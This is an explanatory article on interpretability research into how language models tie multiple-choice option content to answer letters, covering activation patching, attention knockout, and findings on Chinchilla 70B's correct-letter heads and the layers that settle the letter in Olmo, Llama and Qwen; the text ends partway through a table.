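# How language models link the content of multiple-choice options to their letters

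## What a model must do to answer with a letter, and how researchers trace it

Multiple-choice questions are a standard way to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options with a letter in front of each and ends where the answer should go. The tester takes whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest as the model's answer. This takes little compute, since one pass through the network yields an answer, but it doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. The model may lack the relevant fact, or it may identify the right option but fail to give its letter. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have studied the internal workings of transformers, the dominant type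 of language model, to learn how they match the chosen option to its letter.

### The Colors task and symbol binding

To answer "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with the options A yellow, B grey, C blue and D pink, a model has to find the option that fits, yellow, and then produce its letter, A. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed this task, Copying Colors from Context (Colors for short), to make finding the option trivial. The prompt states the colour, and the three wrong options are random picks from the dataset's ten colours. Every model they tested got every item right when asked for the colour word instead of a letter, so a model that fails the lettered version is failing at the format.

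The set is small, with 105 test items plus three used as worked examples in the prompt. Its simplicity also makes a signal for "correct" hard to distinguish from a signal for "seen before" inside the network, because the right option is always the one whose word has already appeared in the question. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) raise this problem in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, and also note that a model may have the colour of a familiar object stored in its weights and need not take it from the prompt. They replace the object's name with "this object" and add a set of school science questions as a harder check.

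The model must still connect an option's content with its letter and produce that letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this task multiple choice symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They tested for it by shuffling the options. Given the order pizza, lollipop, French beans, OpenAI's GPT-3 put the highest probability on A. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still put the highest probability on A, so its answer had changed from pizza to French beans.

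To measure this, Robinson and colleagues gave a model each question with its options in every possible order, recorded which content it picked each time, and calculated the share of orders in which it picked its most frequent choice. Four options allow 24 orders. A model that always answers A picks each option's content in six of them, so it scores 25%, the minimum. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to this minimum, while Codex and the larger of two InstructGPT models, both fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. The measure ignores correctness, so a model that picks the same wrong content in every order scores 100%.

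A model with weak symbol binding can know the right answer but fail to give its letter. On the full set of those science questions, GPT-3 reached 57.4% when Robinson and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, using the best of three normalisations, but only 41.4% when it had to give a letter. Codex did better with letters, scoring 83.0% compared with 65.6% for the text. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) later found that selection bias, a model's sensitivity to how the options are presented, survives supervised fine-tuning, and they attributed it mainly to poor symbol binding. Tests like these can detect when binding fails, but finding out how it works when it succeeds requires looking inside the network.

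### What a letter token can read

The models in question are decoder-only transformers. For every token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is the output of the attention sublayer, and m is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Because both sublayers add their output to the same vector, researchers call that vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the network normalises the vector at the final position (on the corn item, the colon at the end of the prompt) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

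Only attention moves information from one position to another, so symbol binding must rely on it. Each of the many heads in an attention sublayer computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. Because keys and values are separate, the information that draws a head's attention to a position can differ from the information the head copies from it. For example, a head could attend to the token A because its key marks it as the first item in a list, and copy a value that raises the logit of A.

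A decoder also has a causal mask. It sets the match score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. On the corn item, leaving out the full stops after the letters, this gives:

| Token | Earlier tokens it can read |
|---|---|
| A | the question |
| yellow | the question, A |
| newline after "yellow" | the question, A, yellow |
| B | the question, A, yellow, the newline |
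| grey | all of these, and B |
| final colon | the whole prompt |

Each letter comes before its option's content, so the vector at A holds nothing, at any layer, about which word follows it in the list. It can take in the word "yellow" from the question, but replacing yellow with pink beside A, without changing the question, leaves the vector at A exactly the same. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) based part of their argument on this constraint in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. An attention head cannot find the right letter simply by searching for "the letter that belongs to yellow", because no letter token carries that label.

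### Routes from content to letter

The information can still get through by way of the final position. A head there attends to "yellow" and copies something about it into the residual stream. In a later layer, another head forms a query from this information and looks up the letter. The query has to match the key at A, but that key contains nothing about which content is beside it, so the query must use something that A does have, such as its place at the top of the list. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, which attend from the final position to the letter of the right option, fit this description.

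Information can also collect at tokens that come after the letter. At "Yellow", the model can attend to the A before it, so that one position can hold both letter and content, and the model can then retrieve the letter from there at the final position. Lieberum and colleagues mention that one might have expected this arrangement beforehand. The option boundary, the newline that ends the option, can also collect information, since the whole option comes before it. So can the next letter, as when the position of B encodes that the previous option was right. Wong and colleagues note that any running record of the best option so far has to be stored after that option, so the first letter can never hold one.

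With such marks in place, the letters might even be enough by themselves. Lieberum and colleagues describe a possible head that gives zero weight to every letter after the correct option, and gives each of the other letters an attention score that grows with the number of wrong options before it. If the correct option is C, A has no wrong options before it, B has one and C has two, while D gets zero weight because it comes after C. The head therefore selects C, even though no content from the options has moved to the final position.

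Finally, a letter and its content could share a tag for their option's place in the order. If A and yellow are both tagged "first", the model can get from yellow to "first" and then to A, even though the A token holds no information about the option text that follows it. The causal mask permits this because each token can register how many options came before it. The idea of such an ordering index comes from research on entity tracking, in which a model must recall which attribute belongs to which entity in a text.

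These routes can coexist, and even a lookup from the final position seems to need some kind of index. They differ in where the information is at a given layer and which attention links have carried it there. Researchers can't tell the routes apart from the output alone, so they intervene on the model's internal computation.

### Activation patching

The most common intervention replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. The corn item can illustrate how Wiegreffe and colleagues apply this to multiple-choice prompts.

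1. Run the model with yellow beside A. It answers A.
2. Run it on the same question with, say, grey beside A and yellow beside B. It answers B. Save the residual stream at the final position after each layer.
3. Go back to the prompt with yellow beside A. After one chosen layer, overwrite the vector at the final position with the saved vector from the same layer. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read off the logits of the four letters.
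4. Repeat for every layer.

An early patch should leave the answer at A, because the prompt still has yellow beside A and the final position takes in information from the options in later layers. A patch after the last layer must change the answer to B, since the logits depend only on the patched vector. Researchers look for the layer where the answer switches, because from that layer on, the final position holds something that determines the answer.

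That something cannot be the bare content "yellow", because yellow is the right content in both runs, and looking up its letter in the patched run would lead back to A. It could be the letter B. It could also be "second option", since the second letter is B in both prompts. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires prompts in which the second option has a letter other than B.

To compare patches, researchers use a recovery score, which Wong and colleagues call faithfulness:

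recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the run that supplies the activation, here the one with yellow beside B, and "corrupted" is the run that receives it. Each term is the logit of the clean answer, B. A score of 0 means the patch did not change this logit, and 1 means the patch fully restored it to its value in the clean run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends a variant that uses the difference between two logits, here B minus A, in the same formula. The following table uses invented logits to show how the two versions can disagree.

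| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | Score from B | Score from B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (yellow beside B) | 8 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted (yellow beside A) | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch that carries the answer over | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Patch that adds 4 to both letters | 17 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Patch that only does damage | 9 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

When a patch is scored by the logit of B alone, one that raises both letters' logits equally gets half the full score, even though the model prefers A as strongly as before. Scoring by the difference between the two logits fixes this, but a patch that only destroys the preference for A, without carrying over any information about B, still scores 0.54. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this case and recommend checking the individual logits as well. Probabilities are a worse measure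 because the same change in a logit can change them by very different amounts. In the paper's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of score. Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. On the corn item, the parts of the network that recognise a multiple-choice question, or that limit the output to letters, do the same thing in both runs, so patching does not detect them. Some earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping matched words on a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states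 that did not occur in training, and they recommend swaps. In the corn item, moving "yellow" from A to B keeps both prompts natural.

The direction of a patch also matters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from the clean run into the corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore an answer, while patching the other way shows what is necessary for it. If a model outputs a letter only when two heads both work correctly, restoring one head in the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks it. If either head could produce the letter alone, the results would be reversed. On the corn item, both prompts are intact, so a single patch tests both whether A breaks and whether B is restored.

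Wong and colleagues object that earlier studies intervened mainly at the final position. If the model has already tied yellow to its letter at, say, the newline, a patch at the final position picks up the result but misses the binding itself.

### Direct and total effect

A patch to a single component, such as one attention head, measures its total effect: all later layers recompute with the new value, and the change in the output includes everything they do with it. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logits by itself. Because the final vector is a sum of all the components' outputs, Lieberum and colleagues can calculate it for every component from a single run:

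direct effect = W · f / RMS

In this formula, f is the component's output at the final position, W is the unembedding matrix, and RMS is the root mean square of the final residual stream. Chinchilla scales its vectors by this RMS before the last step. The researchers then subtract the average over A, B, C and D, so a component that contributes equally to all four letters scores zero.

A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. A head that fetches content for another head to use may add almost nothing directly to any letter's logit but still determine the answer, which gives it a large total effect and a small direct one. A component can also have a large direct effect but a small total effect if it strongly raises A's logit and a later component cancels the increase.

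Later components may also compensate for the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when a researcher disables the main head. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that normally adds 10 to a logit (again an invented figure) would then appear to add only 3. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in a normal run. Path patching helps by changing only what one component passes to one other component, so researchers can tell whether a head affects the output directly or through a second head.

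### Vocabulary projection and probes

Two further methods read activations without changing them. In vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, researchers treat an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. They normalise it, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and see which tokens score high. On the corn item, they can do this at each layer for the residual stream at the final position and note where A's score rises clearly above those of B, C and D. This needs no second prompt, but it detects only what the unembedding matrix can already translate into tokens. The vector may hold the answer in another form, such as "first option", well before A stands out. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat a null result in the early layers as uninformative and rely on patching there.

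A probe has a wider reach. It is a simple classifier, trained on activations from many prompts to predict some property, for example whether an option is the right one. In the linear form used by Wong and colleagues it computes

p = σ(w · r + b)

where r is the residual stream at some position, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the direction w, so a probe can find information that vocabulary projection overlooks. A high score establishes that the information is there and that a linear rule can extract it. The rest of the network may never use it. The repeated word in the Colors task is a trap here as well, since a probe trained on it might learn to detect repetition. Wong and colleagues therefore train on the science questions and only then apply the probe to colours. To test whether the model uses the signal, they patch the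 residual stream along the probe's direction alone.

### Attention knockout

Patching the residual stream shows where decisive information is, but it shows less about how that information got there. To trace the route, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced a method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that extends the causal mask. For a chosen position r and an earlier position c, they set the match score to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so that r receives no information from c in that layer. If the probability of the answer then drops sharply, important information had to pass from c to r there.

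They were studying factual recall, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the final position from attending to other tokens in a window of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens (here, "Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were lower down. Because each drop comes from blocking a whole window, it cannot be attributed to a single layer.

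Findings from one model family may also not hold in another. Geva and colleagues concluded that early MLPs gather facts at the subject's last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more at that position than the MLPs do. The 2025 study used a blunter knockout that blocks a module's whole output instead of single links.

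On the corn item, the obvious test is to block attention from the final colon to the token A. If the model can no longer answer, that supports the lookup from the final position. If it still answers correctly, there are at least two explanations. The model may not need the letter token at all, or "yellow", the newline or B may have picked up the letter in an earlier layer and passed it to the final position. To distinguish between these, researchers would also have to block attention within the option, from "yellow" and the newline back to A.

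## Chinchilla 70B and the attention heads that look up the correct letter

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first detailed account of how a large model gets from the right option to its letter. They studied Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and far smaller models from later families can do what only its largest version could. The study is still the starting point because later researchers adopted its names for the components and compared their own models with Chinchilla.

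### Model size and the ability to give a letter

The researchers first compared three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt included five worked examples. The researchers scored every model twice, once by the letter it gave and once by the text of the options.

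| Chinchilla size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model does no better than guessing (25%) when scored by letter, but it reaches 32% when scored by text, so it seems to have some relevant knowledge that it can't express as a letter. This is weak evidence, though, because 32% is only seven points above chance and low accuracy on hard exam questions has many possible causes.

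A synthetic test gave a clearer result because it required no knowledge. In one prompt, the models had to pick the option corresponding to "concent" from "concent", "confi", "rout" and "cand". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct letter) matched the loss from giving each of the four letters a 25% probability. They could narrow the answer to A, B, C or D but could not identify the correct letter.

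Lieberum and colleagues suggested that only the largest model learned to handle multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in the training data. They thought this more likely than symbol binding being inherently hard for a neural network. Later models fit this view. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* describes a very similar word-matching test on Meta's Llama 3 models, in which a version with only 3 billion parameters scored above 90%. The size at which binding appears in Chinchilla is therefore specific to that family and its training.

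### Forty-five components near the output

To find the parts of Chinchilla 70B that produce the letter, the researchers chose six MMLU topics on which the model does particularly well and left out the worked examples. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be a bare letter. Without the bracket, the model would have spread its probability over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

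They then calculated the direct effect of every head and MLP on the right letter's logit, relative to the average logit of the four letters, and averaged it over 128 prompts. A few components had a moderately high effect, and many others had small ones. The top 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs), fewer than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the summed positive direct effect. That sum leaves out components that consistently lower the right letter's logit, so the 45 do not account for 80% of the final logit.

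Because later components can cancel a direct effect, the researchers also patched all 45 together. They inserted the activations from one question while the model was answering another, and checked whether it now gave the first question's letter. They used 128 prompts for each of the four letters. The patch recovered most of the loss and most of the accuracy on the chosen topics.

This makes it likely that the 45 components carry the answer in the final stage before the output. It shows little about how the model found the answer, because the patched-in activations already included the effects of all the earlier components in the run they came from. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that patching in this direction finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components through which the answer passes, rather than every component that helps produce it.

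### The types of heads and the specialised MLPs

The researchers grouped the 32 heads by which positions they attend to from the end of the prompt. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head copies almost nothing from a position with a tiny value vector, even if it attends to it strongly. The heads fell into four groups, though the boundaries were blurred and a few heads fit none of them.

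Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option, whichever letter that is. The head with the largest direct effect, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), is one of them. Single-letter heads mostly attend to the same letter on every question, and uniform heads attend to all four letters about equally. Amplification heads sit late in the network and attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. The researchers suspect that these heads strengthen information that has already reached those tokens, but they infer this only from the heads' location and attention pattern.

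A single-letter head cannot choose the answer alone. If it always attends to B, it reads a letter token that comes before the text of the second option and so can't contain information about whether that option is right. D is a partial exception, since the model has processed three options by then and could in principle arrive at D by elimination. Several single-letter heads might still combine into a general rule, and the paper leaves this possibility open. In the comments on co-author Neel Nanda's forum post announcing the paper, a member of the team mentions a hunch that some single-letter heads are early forms of correct-letter heads, but the team never investigated this.

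Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised too. They strongly raise the logits of one or two letters when those letters are correct. When another letter is correct, they have little effect on its logit or even lower it. So Chinchilla's general ability to answer with a letter comes partly from components that handle only some of the cases. It is uncertain how specialised the MLPs are, because the researchers treated each MLP layer as one unit, although it contains many neurons that may do different things.

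### The route through the final position

The correct-letter heads attend to the letters themselves, which is evidence against the idea that the model retrieves the letter from the option's content. Since a letter's position contains no information about the content after it, information at the final position must determine which letter these heads attend to.

Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find which components direct the correct-letter heads' attention. For each component at the final position, they replaced only what it passes to a correct-letter head, again with activations from another question, and recorded whether that head's attention moved to the other question's correct letter. Patching head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) shifted attention most consistently. This head has a small direct effect on the logits but a very large total effect, as expected of a component that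 acts mainly through others.

Five more heads had a strong influence. Two of them (L19 H51 and L26 H20), like L24 H18, attend to the last tokens of the right option's content, and the researchers named these three heads content gatherers. Sometimes these heads split their attention between two options, which may mean the model is unsure. The other three (L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56) attend mostly to the final two tokens of the prompt. The researchers speculate that these heads clean up or strengthen the content gatherers' output.

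Applied to the corn question, the proposed route runs as follows:

1. By about layer 24, content gatherers at the final position attend to the end of "yellow" and copy information from it.
2. Heads in the next ten or so layers may strengthen this information.
3. Around layer 40, correct-letter heads turn it into a query, which matches the key at A.
4. They copy the value at A, which raises the logit of A.

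Attending to A doesn't automatically make a model output A, so the last step needs its own explanation. The researchers calculated what each correct-letter head would add to the logits if it put all its attention on one letter. They repeated the calculation with the vectors at the letter positions from successive layers and found that the signal for the letter's identity grows steadily with depth. This signal comes from many MLPs at the letter positions, mostly after layer 15, which behave the same way whichever option is correct. The researchers call them symbol-binding MLPs, although they only reinforce the letter's identity and don't connect it with any content. Different correct-letter heads rely on different MLPs to some extent.

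The evidence for these links varies, and the circuit diagram in the paper uses dashed lines for connections that the researchers had not proven.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Right option's last tokens to final position | Attention patterns of the content gatherers | Preliminary support |
| Content gatherers to the query of correct-letter heads | Path patching, clearest for L24 H18 | Preliminary support |
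| Letter to its own logit | Direct effects and the calculation above | Supported |
| Correct-letter heads to amplification heads to output | Late layers and attention patterns | Hypothesis |
| Earlier words of an option to its last token | None | Open |
| Question to the query of the content gatherers | None | Speculation |
| Source of the keys at the letters | None | Open |

One speculation is that the final position holds a compressed version of the question, which the content gatherers compare with each option. If so, the model would choose between the options in these heads. If not, the model might have marked the right option earlier, and the content gatherers would only have to find the mark.

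A step in the middle of the route is also unexplained, since a query about yellow cannot locate A. Either L24 H18 copies information like "first option" or "A", or later layers derive it from what the head copies. The last token of "yellow" could supply this information, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

Work on newer models suggests what may fill this gap. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how persuasive text changes a model's answers in Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. They found a few heads that attend from the final position mainly to the newline after an option. The vectors at the option tokens already fell into four clusters, one for each option, and the heads copied the option's identity to the final position. Sun and colleagues consider these heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. They fairly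 describe the analysis of content gatherers as preliminary, since the 2023 paper covers them only in an appendix. Their results can't establish what L24 H18 copied in Chinchilla, but they show that the end of an option can hold the information the route needs. Where models store this information may vary. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) also treats the closing newline as the natural token to represent an option, but reports that the letter token can play this part in some models.

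### Whether the letters record which option was right

Lieberum and colleagues raise an alternative in which the letters alone are enough, because each one can record whether an earlier option was right. Head L30 H45 may work roughly this way, judging by its attention pattern. The researchers did not test this further, and they list the head among those that fit no group.

For the correct-letter heads, their own data count against this alternative. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts and the prompt's deviation from that average:

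q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

q̄ and k̄ are the averages, and q′ and k′ are the deviations. The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they cannot favour any of them. The term q̄ · k′ would be high for the right letter if that letter's key had a feature that matched the average query, which is the same for every question. The last term is high when this question's query matches this letter's key.

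On 1,024 prompts, divided equally among the four correct letters, only the last term distinguished the right letter in these heads. If the heads used a fixed query to find a letter marked "correct", q̄ · k′ would also have distinguished it. The heads attend almost entirely to option letters, so the average query probably separates those letters from all other tokens instead.

A mark could also sit on the option's content or on the newline after it, where the content gatherers might find it. The evidence from other models is mixed. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* compares ordinary prompts with prompts in which the question comes after the options. In the second format, the model can't compute which option is right while it reads them, so it can't mark the right one. Yet in the three Llama 3 set-ups it examines, almost the same heads had the highest direct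 effects in both formats, including heads that attend to the right letter and others that attend to the newline after the right option. The post concludes that marks on the options can't be the main mechanism.

A ranking by direct effect is not enough to support that conclusion, and the post acknowledges that a mechanism based on marks might work through indirect effects or use the same heads. In Chinchilla, for example, L24 H18 works mostly by changing the queries of later heads. If a model found the right option in different ways in the two formats but looked up its letter in the same way, the same heads could rank highest in both.

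Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report evidence for such marks in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and decomposed its activations into features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. The heads that carried information from option B to the final position responded to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. The researchers weakened these features on B and added them to A or C, and they report that these interventions validated the mechanism. However, they tested a single question, and the tokens they changed ran from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content, which includes the next letter. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a mark on the content from the kind of record that Lieberum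 and colleagues imagined on the following letter.

### Three dimensions and the "Nth item" reading

Lieberum and colleagues collected queries, keys and values from 1,024 prompts to find out what information a correct-letter head uses to match its query with one letter's key. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys, and 80% to 90% of the variation in the values.

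The researchers then reduced the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions, which hardly changed the heads' direct effects. In a second test, they computed the attention pattern from the three-dimensional queries and keys and patched it into a run on another question. This changed the output as much as patching in a pattern computed from the full vectors.

For L40 H62, the keys of A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster of the right letter. The head could lose everything outside these three dimensions without harm. This is more informative than the number of dimensions, since four equidistant points need exactly three. The queries were less cleanly separated than the keys, and in every correct-letter head the query clusters of at least two letters overlapped noticeably. The researchers suggest that the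 spread of the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

On ordinary prompts, a cluster for B could represent the letter or the second item in the list. The researchers partly ruled out a third possibility, that it represents a fixed position in the prompt, such as the 110th token. They patched attention patterns between questions of different lengths, and the patches still worked even though the letters were at different positions.

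The researchers hypothesised that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". To test this, they changed the prompts but kept the three dimensions they had derived from ordinary ones. Replacing the newlines with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The three dimensions therefore appear to encode some information about both an item's position and its specific letter. A pure "Nth item" code would have carried over to the new letters in full, and a code that only identified A, B, C and D should not have carried over at all.

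The geometry of L40 H62 suggests what was lost with new letters. The keys still pointed in nearly the same directions as before, and the queries mostly did too, but both lay closer to their averages, which weakens the match considerably. As an invented example, suppose the right letter has a matching score of 6 and the other three have 0. If the deviations of both query and key shrink to half their length, the score of 6 falls to 1.5. The right letter's share of the head's attention to all four letters then drops from 99% to 60%.

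Lieberum and colleagues mention another explanation, that Chinchilla may have seen many lists marked A, B, C, D in training and very few marked X, P, B, G. The same "Nth item" code could then be weaker for unusual letters, with no separate code for the letters' identity. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In the comments on Nanda's post, the same member of the team argues that a model should be expected to combine such signals. If "second item", "labelled B" and even the number of wrong options so far all point to the same letter, using them together works better than relying on one. If the second option is always labelled B in training, learning to tell the two signals apart wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Wiegreffe and colleagues summarise the finding as heads that promote a letter according to its place in the order of symbols, though this doesn't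 hold entirely for symbols other than A, B, C and D.

The test with numbers is harder to interpret. Chinchilla performed poorly when the options were numbered 1 to 4, even without any intervention, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute. The researchers had also changed the format, because the tokeniser would have merged a number with its brackets into one token, and they had to count several ways of writing each number as the same answer. In an informal check, the values at the numbers seemed intact, but the heads paid almost no attention to them, which suggests that the lookup failed at matching queries to keys rather than at copying. The test couldn't show how well the three dimensions transfer to numbers, because the mechanism barely worked on these prompts.

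The researchers also tried to write the behaviour of a correct-letter head as a short program. The program finds the letter whose item number matches that of the right answer and raises that letter's logit. They warn that "item number" only approximates what the keys contain, and that the difference could matter on odd prompts, such as one with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. In his post, Nanda calls the "Nth item" interpretation "pretty messy" and guesses that the same is true at all model sizes.

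### Disagreement between direct and total effects

The researchers singled out the 45 components by ranking direct effects, which did not match the total effects well. When they patched each of the 45 separately, the two with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects. They had no satisfying explanation, but they suggest that later parts of the model may weaken logits that have become too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, or that the calculation of direct effects may be inaccurate because it treats the final normalisation as fixed.

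*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), another DeepMind study from the same year with some of the same authors, makes the first suggestion more plausible. It examined how Chinchilla 7B completes factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer changed. In their examples, a later attention layer partly made up for the loss. Late MLPs also tended to push down the model's top token when an attention layer had raised it strongly, and pushed less when the researchers had disabled that layer. As a result, direct effects exceeded total effects for most prompts and layers. But the 7B model can't answer with letters, so we can only guess whether the same thing happens in the 70B model's correct-letter heads.

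The total effects also varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Head L30 H26, for instance, had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some questions. On questions where B was correct, nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching in one of them from such a question made B less likely. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this. They suspect that backup components distort the results of patching a single component, which would fit with the success of patching all 45 together. They considered removing components with a low total effect from the list, but kept them because of these irregularities. Some of the 45 may therefore have little influence on the answer, despite their high direct effects.

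## The layer at which the answer reaches the final position in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

Chinchilla is a closed model, so outside researchers could not examine its heads. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead studied open models, looking for the layer after which the final position holds the information that determines the letter. The first version of their study, from 2024, used prompts with two options. The revised version, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, used newer models and four options. Some of the findings changed between versions.

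### Choosing models that answer consistently

The revised version analyses Olmo 0724 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. "Instruct" means the developers trained the model further to follow instructions. The largest has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters.

The questions come from three datasets. Colors needs no knowledge, MMLU needs a lot, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model read a short text and pick the most plausible of four continuations. The researchers drew 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag and put three worked examples before every question. Leaving out the examples made little difference for strong models.

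Patching compares two runs in which the model gives different letters, so it can't be used on a model that always answers B. To find suitable models, the researchers placed the right option at each position in turn and averaged the accuracy. A model that always answers B scores 25%. They repeated the test with two less common sets of symbols, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4, and compared models by their lowest average. In the 2024 version, where guessing gives 50%, a model had to reach 70% with the letters A and B and again with C and D. Only two of the Olmo and Llama 2 models passed on every dataset, Olmo-7B-SFT and Llama 2 13B Chat, both of which are fine-tuned.

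The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly in both prompts for patching, so the results describe how binding works when it succeeds. The 2024 version includes one check on failures. When Olmo-7B-SFT chose the wrong option on HellaSwag, its internal activity looked much the same as when it gave the same letter correctly. So the last stage seems to handle whichever option the model has chosen, whether or not it is correct.

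### Patching whole layers and single components

As in the corn example, the two prompts contain the same question with the right answer at different letters, and the researchers replace activations only at the final position. If replacing the whole residual stream after layer 24 changes the answer but replacing it after layer 23 does not, layer 24 must have added the decisive information. To find out which part of the layer added it, the researchers replace only the attention output or only the MLP output. They can also replace the contribution of a single head.

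The layer that patching identifies may not be the first to write useful information at the final position, because patching doesn't detect information that both runs share, such as the content "yellow".

### Layer 24 in Olmo

In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, layer 24 of 32 determines which letter the model chooses. Patching in activations from another prompt well before this layer leaves the answer unchanged, while patching after it switches the answer to the other prompt's. On HellaSwag, layers 22 and 23 also contribute slightly.

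The change comes from attention, which is the only way information can arrive from another position. The researchers patched the heads of the last ten layers one at a time on part of HellaSwag and traced the effect at layer 24 to a single head. They did not test heads below layer 22, because patching the whole attention output of those layers had shown no effect.

A single head, L24 H18, also had a large total effect in Chinchilla. No backup head seems to cancel the patch in Olmo. But the test does not show whether the Olmo head writes the letter itself or the option's place in the list.

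In the 2024 version, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly sharp switch at layer 21 of Olmo-7B-SFT. The switch was the same on HellaSwag and Colors, although the model was much better at Colors. Patching in the opposite direction gave the same result. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the influence of the patch built up gradually over layers 15 to 21 of 40. The abstract of the 2024 version attributed the prediction of the letter to "a single middle layer". In the published abstract, they changed this to "a few middle layers", which fits the evidence better.

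The important layers also differ among the newer models. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, Wiegreffe and colleagues identify layers 20, 22 and 23 as important. The important layer numbers in one model therefore can't be used to predict those in another, even one of similar size. Within one model, however, the letter is settled at the same stage across datasets. This supports the idea that a model uses the same mechanism to give a letter on easy and hard questions, though it may find the right content in different ways.

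### Why the letter becomes visible only later

Vocabulary projection places the answer's arrival at the final position in later layers than patching does. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, the score of the right letter rises most at layers 26 and 29, although a patch at layer 24 already determines the answer. The 2024 version shows the same delay.

| Model | Layers | Patch changes the answer | Vocabulary projection |
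|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 0724 7B Instruct | 32 | Layer 24, with a little from 22 and 23 | Largest rises at layers 26 and 29 |
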